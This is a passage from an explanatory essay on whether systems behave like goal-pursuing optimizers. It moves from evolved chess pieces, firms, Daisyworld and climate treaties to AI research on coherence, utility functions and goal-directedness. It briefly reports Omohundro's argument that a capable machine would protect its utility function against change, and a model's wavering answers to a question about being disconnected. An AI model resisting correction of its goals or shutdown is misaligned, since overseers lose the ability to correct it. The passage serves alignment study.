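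The opponent was Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which the researchers weakened by making it play its third-best move. Pieces that moved at random lost or drew all 50 of their games. Pieces with hand-written rules won about 20 per cent of theirs. The researchers then evolved 13 settings, keeping those that won most often. The best team won 44 per cent of its games against an opponent that played either its second- or third-best move.

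Kofman and colleagues put the average strength of their teams at 750 on the Elo scale, roughly a casual player's level, and the maximum at 1,050. They rate the stronger version of their opponent at about 500. A player rated 750 should score 81 per cent against that opponent, counting a draw as half a win, but a team that wins 44 per cent of its games can score at most 72 per cent, by drawing all the rest. The ratings of the pieces are therefore probably too high, or that of the opponent too low.

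Evolution changed the weights of the pieces' motives. Hunger, the motive to feed themselves, could have a weight of up to 5, but in the best teams it fell to between 0.05 and 0.2. The weight for moving a piece that had been idle rose to between 2.7 and 3.6. The pieces also did better when they ignored threats to their own king and advanced on the enemy's.

Kofman and colleagues describe checkmate as a goal of the collective that emerged without being programmed. Their own results can test this, because capturing pieces usually goes along with winning but can prevent a win near the end of a game. A team pursuing a win would leave the enemy king a legal move until it could deliver checkmate. These teams often captured nearly everything and then left the king with no legal move while it was not under attack, which is stalemate, a draw. Campitelli, a former chess coach, compared the hand-built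 team to a clever six-year-old who has just learned the rules and has no concept of checkmate.

In these endgames, "each piece wants to capture" predicts the moves better than "the team wants to win". The researchers selected teams for winning, which made the teams better at it without giving them winning as a goal. The pieces were also less independent than the title suggests, because a central program always chose which piece moved. Adding a drive to threaten enemy pieces raised the win rate from 20 to 42 per cent for pieces that could see the whole board. According to Campitelli, this drive made the team worse in the opening but more likely to deliver checkmate at the end, because the team constantly gave check.

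### Firms that leave money on the table

A firm has an owner, a budget and usually a stated aim of making money, so it should be one of the best cases for a goal model. But many firms don't do things that would clearly raise their profits.

In 2007, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen published a survey of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers scored each firm on 18 practices, such as whether it tracked its output and rewarded good workers. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Poor management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son.

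Such correlations can't show that better management would have helped the badly run firms, so Bloom and others ran an experiment on large textile firms in India. They gave some plants free advice from consultants, who introduced basic routines such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity at those plants rose by about 17 per cent in the first year. Many owners hadn't known about the practices or hadn't believed they would increase profits. The owners could still have wanted profit, but an observer who assumed that their firms had already found the most profitable methods would have been wrong.

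Pricing is harder to explain by ignorance, because retail chains have detailed records of what they sell. Suppose a jar of coffee costs a chain €2. At a price of *p* euros, its shop in a rich town sells 10 × (10 − p) jars a day, and its shop in a poor town sells 10 × (6 − p). The best price is €6 in the rich town and €4 in the poor one, for a total daily profit of €160 + €40 = €200. If the chain charges the same price in both towns, its best price is €5, for a daily profit of €180.

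Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found in 2019 that most American food, drugstore and general merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices at all their stores. They estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year by doing so. Managers mentioned habit and a wish to protect the brand, and a chain that avoids angering customers may lose less than the estimate suggests. But the differences in average prices between chains were roughly what profit maximization predicts. A profit model therefore predicts well which chain will be expensive, but poorly how one chain's prices will vary between towns.

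### What competition can select

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms needn't calculate the best policy, because competition removes those that happen to choose badly. There is good evidence that competition does remove some of these firms. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the productivity growth among American shops during the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing.

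But competition still leaves large differences between firms. According to Chad Syverson, in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Competition can also favour only policies that some firm has tried. If every chain charges €5 for coffee everywhere, none of them goes bankrupt for earning €180 instead of €200. A good policy also has to last long enough for competition to favour it. A firm may owe a profitable year to luck, or lose whatever made it successful when it replaces its managers, whereas the workers in a daughter ant colony inherit their rules genetically.

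Competition therefore supports a modest model of firms as pursuing goals. We can expect most surviving firms to cover their costs and respond to large, obvious opportunities, but we shouldn't expect them to have found the best policy available.

A market can produce an efficient outcome even when its traders don't try to make good deals. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders in an experimental market with programs that made random offers. The only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss. The programs still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that prices in such a market settle at the expected level only under some patterns of supply and demand, so real traders' intelligence does matter. Even so, an efficient outcome is weak evidence that the market has a goal, since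 random offers can produce one.

### Daisyworld

A planet can also keep its temperature steady without anything on it aiming at that temperature. In 1983 Andrew Watson and James Lovelock demonstrated this with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet with black daisies, white daisies and bare ground. Lovelock had proposed that life on Earth helps keep the planet habitable, and critics had replied that this would require organisms to plan ahead.

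Black daisies absorb most of the sunlight that reaches them and white ones reflect most of it, so a patch of black daisies is warmer than a patch of white ones. Both kinds grow fastest at 22.5°C and can't grow below 5°C or above 40°C. The area *a* that one colour covers changes according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\,\big(x\,\beta(T) - \gamma\big)$$

where *x* is the share of ground that is still bare, β(T) is the growth rate at the local temperature and γ is the death rate.

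In Watson and Lovelock's Daisyworld model, the planet is cold when the sun is faint, and black daisies do better because they are warmer than their surroundings. As they spread, the planet absorbs more sunlight and warms up. As the sun brightens, the black daisies overheat, white ones take over their ground, and the planet reflects more light.

| Sunlight, relative to the standard level | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Black daisies | White daisies |
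|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10°C | 25°C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 27°C | 22°C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 41°C | 20°C | 10% | 58% |

Without life, this increase in sunlight would warm the planet by about 30 degrees, but with daisies the planet cools slightly. An observer who saw only the temperature might reasonably say that the planet was trying to stay near 22°C, and that description would predict the temperature well over the whole range in the table.

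An observer has to disturb a mechanism to tell whether it is pursuing a goal or only regulating. A man who wants to stay cool opens a window if his fan breaks. But if a disease killed the white daisies on Daisyworld, nothing there would look for another way to reflect light, and the planet would heat up as the sun brightened. In 1998, David Robertson and Jennifer Robinson found that the planet also largely lost its ability to regulate its temperature when they let the daisies evolve to prefer whatever temperature they were living at. Timothy Lenton and Lovelock replied that regulation returns if there are limits to how far the daisies can adapt, as there are for real organisms. In both versions, the temperature depends on what suits the daisies, and if that changes, no part of the planet corrects the temperature.

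The real Earth has a climate regulator that works without life, although plants speed it up. In a warmer climate, rain dissolves certain rocks faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. This process takes hundreds of thousands of years, so it can't offset the coal that people burn this century. Only people can offset those emissions on purpose, and they have twice agreed to try to repair the atmosphere.

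### The ozone layer and the climate

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances it controls. According to the 2022 international scientific assessment, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2025 the Antarctic hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to the American agencies NASA and NOAA.

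Governments have also reversed a rise in emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that these emissions had been increasing since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. People had stated a target, measured a departure from it, found the cause and removed it, which nothing in Daisyworld does.

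In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a goal of holding global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Greenhouse gas emissions have continued to rise. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put them at 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, up 2.3 per cent from 2023, compared with average growth of 0.6 per cent a year in the 2010s. The World Meteorological Organization reported that the concentration of carbon dioxide reached 423.9 parts per million in 2024, after the largest annual rise since modern measurements began.

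The Paris Agreement may still have had some effect. The UN Environment Programme expects about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries keep all their promises. When countries signed the agreement, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for some of the improvement, though government policies helped to make them cheap. An observer in 2015 who took the Paris target as humanity's goal and predicted falling emissions would have been wrong, and would have done better to extend the existing trend in emissions.

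Ozone depletion and climate change gave governments very different incentives. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the substitutes, while fossil fuels still supply around 80 per cent of the world's energy. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States many times more than it cost, even if no other country joined in. Few governments can say that about a rapid end to coal and oil, since most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to people elsewhere.

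The Montreal Protocol gave even selfish governments reasons to join, because it restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it and has a fund, paid for by richer countries, that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

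Humanity's shared aim helps explain why the ozone layer is recovering, even if, as a sceptic might say, each government followed its own interests. Those interests depended partly on trade rules and payments that governments had designed to serve that aim. To predict what would happen to CFC-11 after 2018, it helped to know that the parties to the protocol had an aim, a way of measuring progress and a means of putting pressure on a country that fell short. Modelling the parties as a group with a goal was useful because they had this procedure, just as modelling a court as a group is useful because it keeps to its earlier findings.

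Governments sometimes coordinate on a planetary scale, but they have done so one problem at a time. After the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs to protect the ozone layer, many manufacturers switched to HFCs, which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Pursuing one shared aim was setting back another, and governments didn't agree to phase HFCs down until 2016, almost thirty years after the original treaty. They did it by amending the Protocol, since no institution existed to weigh the ozone layer against the climate.

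## Whether more capable systems behave more like optimizers

A goal-directed model that roughly fits the doctor might fit a more capable mind better or worse. Theorists who think intelligence approaches optimization as its limit expect a better fit, while Goertzel expects a much worse one. Nobody can yet observe a mind far more capable than a human's, but researchers have compared more and less capable AI systems, and their results seem contradictory at first.

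### Why capability might bring coherence

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine able to improve itself would tend to become a consistent maximizer, because inconsistent preferences lead to wasted resources. The money pump is one example, but such waste can also occur when nobody is exploiting the machine. Yudkowsky has made similar arguments.

Suppose a hospital spends €400,000 a year on a treatment that saves one life, and turns down a programme that would save one life for every €100,000. It could save four lives instead of one by moving the money to the programme. It can keep making such gains until every department spends about the same to save a life. It then behaves as if it had a utility function that trades money against lives at a fixed rate.

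Several processes could make a system behave more like an optimizer. Training an AI system on a task weakens habits that get in the way of success. Competition removes systems that waste more than their rivals. A machine that can rewrite its own program could look for inconsistencies in its preferences and repair them. People can't do this. The man who plans to wait for €60 and then takes €50 may know exactly what is wrong with his preferences, but he can't rewrite them to remove his impatience. Like Bostrom, Omohundro expects such a machine to protect its utility function.

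Training and competition only remove waste that has a visible effect. Training corrects mistakes that lower the score on the training tasks, and competition still leaves large differences in productivity between firms. A more capable system also has more activities to keep consistent. Five activities form 10 pairs that could conflict, while 50 form 1,225. There is good reason to expect some pressure toward coherence, but the argument doesn't show that this pressure grows faster than the number of possible conflicts.

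### Goertzel's forecast

Goertzel thinks goals and utility functions are very unlikely to be a good way to describe a mind vastly smarter than ours. He compares people who expect otherwise to a dog that models intelligence as getting meat, having sex and running around. The dog's model has some relevance to human life but misses most of what people do. He suspects "intelligence as optimization" will look just as limited to later minds.

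OpenCog, the AI system he helped design, has formally stated goals, and he considers it far more goal-driven than any person. But he says these goals only guide the system, because other processes in it also shape what it does and can help redefine the goals. He expects a machine's initial goals to serve as scaffolding that it eventually leaves behind.

Goertzel disagrees with Omohundro, arguing that a fixed utility function would be a handicap. Suppose two competing machines can each design their own successors. One will build any successor that looks powerful, while the other will build only those that share its utility function. The first has more designs to choose from, so its descendants should usually win.

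This argument is about which machines survive, while Omohundro's is about what a machine has reason to do, so both could be right. The handicap may also be small, because a machine with a fixed goal can still change everything else about its successor. Goertzel describes the likely winners as systems "simply concerned with creating the most powerful successor systems", so an observer could predict a good deal about them by treating that as their goal. Similarly, a dog would be wrong about what people want, but that doesn't show that people want nothing. To support the forecast, Goertzel would need a system whose behaviour became harder to predict from any simple set of goals as it grew more capable, even for observers who could look for new goals.

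### The survey of 2023

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence" and looked for evidence of it. The theory holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew, who all had or were working toward a PhD and had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four people each listed entities from one category (AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans or institutions), giving 60 in total. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. (One person did two of these jobs.) The coherence group considered how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as optimizing a single fixed utility function, how well it matched a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoided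 undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each person.

Within each category of living creatures, organizations and AI models, the second group judged the entities less coherent when the first group judged them more intelligent. The second group also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

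The study records the impressions of a small group of people with similar backgrounds, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. He also suggests that a clever animal such as a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and only look less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

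The survey may also rate simple systems as too coherent. A commenter in the online discussion *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that the survey's idea of coherence favours simple reactions, and that Sohl-Dickstein himself put a thermostat in the unintelligent but extremely coherent corner of his chart. Since a goal model predicts a thermostat's behaviour no better than a simple mechanical rule does, the survey provides little evidence about where a goal model is useful.

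The trend could still be real in one sense. A comment on a later dispute suggests that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. The commenter distinguishes relative coherence, which is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could, from absolute coherence, which is its ability to coordinate many things at all. A baby has only a few possible actions and uses most of them to get fed or go to sleep. As an adult, the same person may leave far more opportunities unused and still achieve far more.

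Sohl-Dickstein allows for this too, by treating effectiveness as roughly a system's capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the system applies coherently. An animal that applies 80 per cent of a capability of 10 would have an effectiveness of 8, while a person who applies 30 per cent of a capability of 100 would have an effectiveness of 30. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argues that a system's influence on its environment matters more than its coherence, and that the survey is too weak to support Sohl-Dickstein's conclusions.

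### Consistent and random errors

Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at the AI company Anthropic, was one of the researchers. They gave AI models the same task many times and divided the errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

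Suppose two programmers each fail one test in ten. The first always fails the same test, seemingly because she has a settled wrong idea about something. All her error is bias, so her error-incoherence is 0. The second slips at random, failing each of the ten tests on a tenth of his attempts. For each test his bias is 0.1, so his squared bias is 0.01, his variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and his error-incoherence is 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.9.

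Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about AI safety. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

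Their most robust finding is that errors became more random as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random on easy questions and slightly more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer moving step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more quickly at identifying the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

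Averaging several answers also made errors less random. If a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging three independent answers cuts the variance to 0.1 and leaves the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence falls to 0.5. Tests with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini confirmed this pattern. But a system acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

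### The objections to the measure

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a model that almost never fails can count as extremely incoherent. The arithmetic for a single programming test makes this plain:

| Attempts that fail | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
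|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

For one test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that gets better at the test must score as more "incoherent". This probably doesn't explain the finding about length, since models generally made more errors on longer programming tasks, which would lower their incoherence scores if every test worked this way. But because the measure can rise when a model simply makes fewer errors, it is a poor guide to whether a system is becoming less like an optimizer.

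Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number. He expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve, and he is asking what their remaining failures will look like. His claim here is much narrower than his 2023 theory and is compatible with the view that greater capability makes systems more coherent.

The critic also says that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were no more random than smaller models' errors. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and random errors. But one was his own 2023 survey, and the other was the imitation of an optimizer, where small networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.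 One of the researchers also agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

Even the finding about length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the extra randomness may come from the questions rather than the models. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

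### Preferences and effort

Other researchers have measured whether AI models have consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models form coherent value systems, and that these become stronger as the models get larger. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and some random variation σ², so that

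$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84 per cent of the time. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the fitted utilities match the observed choices better in larger models.

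Critics noticed that the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than their content did. Mazeika and colleagues had asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. They interpret the order effect as a sign of indifference, as when a person always picks A if she has no preference. This is reasonable if a model picks whichever option comes first, because averaging the two orders then gives each option 50 per cent. Critics also object that these answers come from forced choices, and that a model might behave differently with other instructions or in a real task. There is some support for this worry from the shoppers in southern China, whose consistency in a game was unrelated to their consistency in the supermarket.

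In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues bring the method closer to real decisions by measuring beliefs as well as choices. They ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would do, then find the costs that best explain its decisions. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disease at 30 per cent and recommends treatment. If it is minimizing expected cost, it must count a missed case as at least 7/3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If it then recommends against treating a similar patient with a 40 per cent chance of the disease, no fixed pair of costs explains both decisions.

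A system with consistent preferences may still not use all its abilities to satisfy them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. It measures a model's abilities on subtasks, then checks whether the model uses them in a larger task. If a model could score 90 by using all its measured skills, a random strategy scores 50, and the model scores 70, it has achieved only half of the possible improvement over random. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information.

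Whether more capable systems behave more like optimizers depends on the task. *Do LLMs have desires* reports that telling models to give their absolute best effort didn't improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, apparently because they were already doing their best. The same instruction did improve some persuasive essays, grant abstracts and translations, so researchers can use those tasks to check whether a model works harder for an outcome it claims to prefer.

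A model can also fail because it misunderstands its situation, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. It trains probes to read from that activity the model's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for the next few steps. An agent that walks into a wall may look aimless, but the step makes sense if the probes show that it believed there was a door there. Probing could therefore help detect goals that a system pursues based on false beliefs, which purely behavioural measures such as MEG miss.

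### How the findings fit together

These results are compatible if coherence is more than one quantity. A cook may always prefer soup to salad, burn the soup at random because she loses track of time, and never taste it although she knows how. She can have consistent preferences, make random errors and leave some of her ability unused, all at once.

Random errors can also persist while a system gets much better at long tasks. Suppose an agent has to complete a series of steps and any error ruins the task. If it makes errors on 1 per cent of steps, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent raises that to 693 steps, even if the remaining errors are just as random.

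AI models have improved greatly at such tasks. The research organization METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human takes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest its tasks can measure reliably. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, so the proportion of errors that are random may be different in the newest models.

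A system fits the optimizer model only if its preferences stay consistent and it uses its abilities to satisfy them. The model can still fit a system that makes random errors, such as a person who answers the same question differently on two days, because results scattered around a goal are still evidence of that goal. Bias is a bigger problem for the model if it shows that the system reliably does something other than pursue the goal the observer assumed, although a different goal may then fit.

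Consistent answers also don't show that a model behaves like an optimizer unless they predict its actions. If a model's answers favor saving a forest over saving a painting, a utility function fitted to those answers should predict which one the model will work harder to save during a long task in which nobody asks it to choose. Larger models give more consistent answers, which makes that prediction easier to state but doesn't show that it is true.
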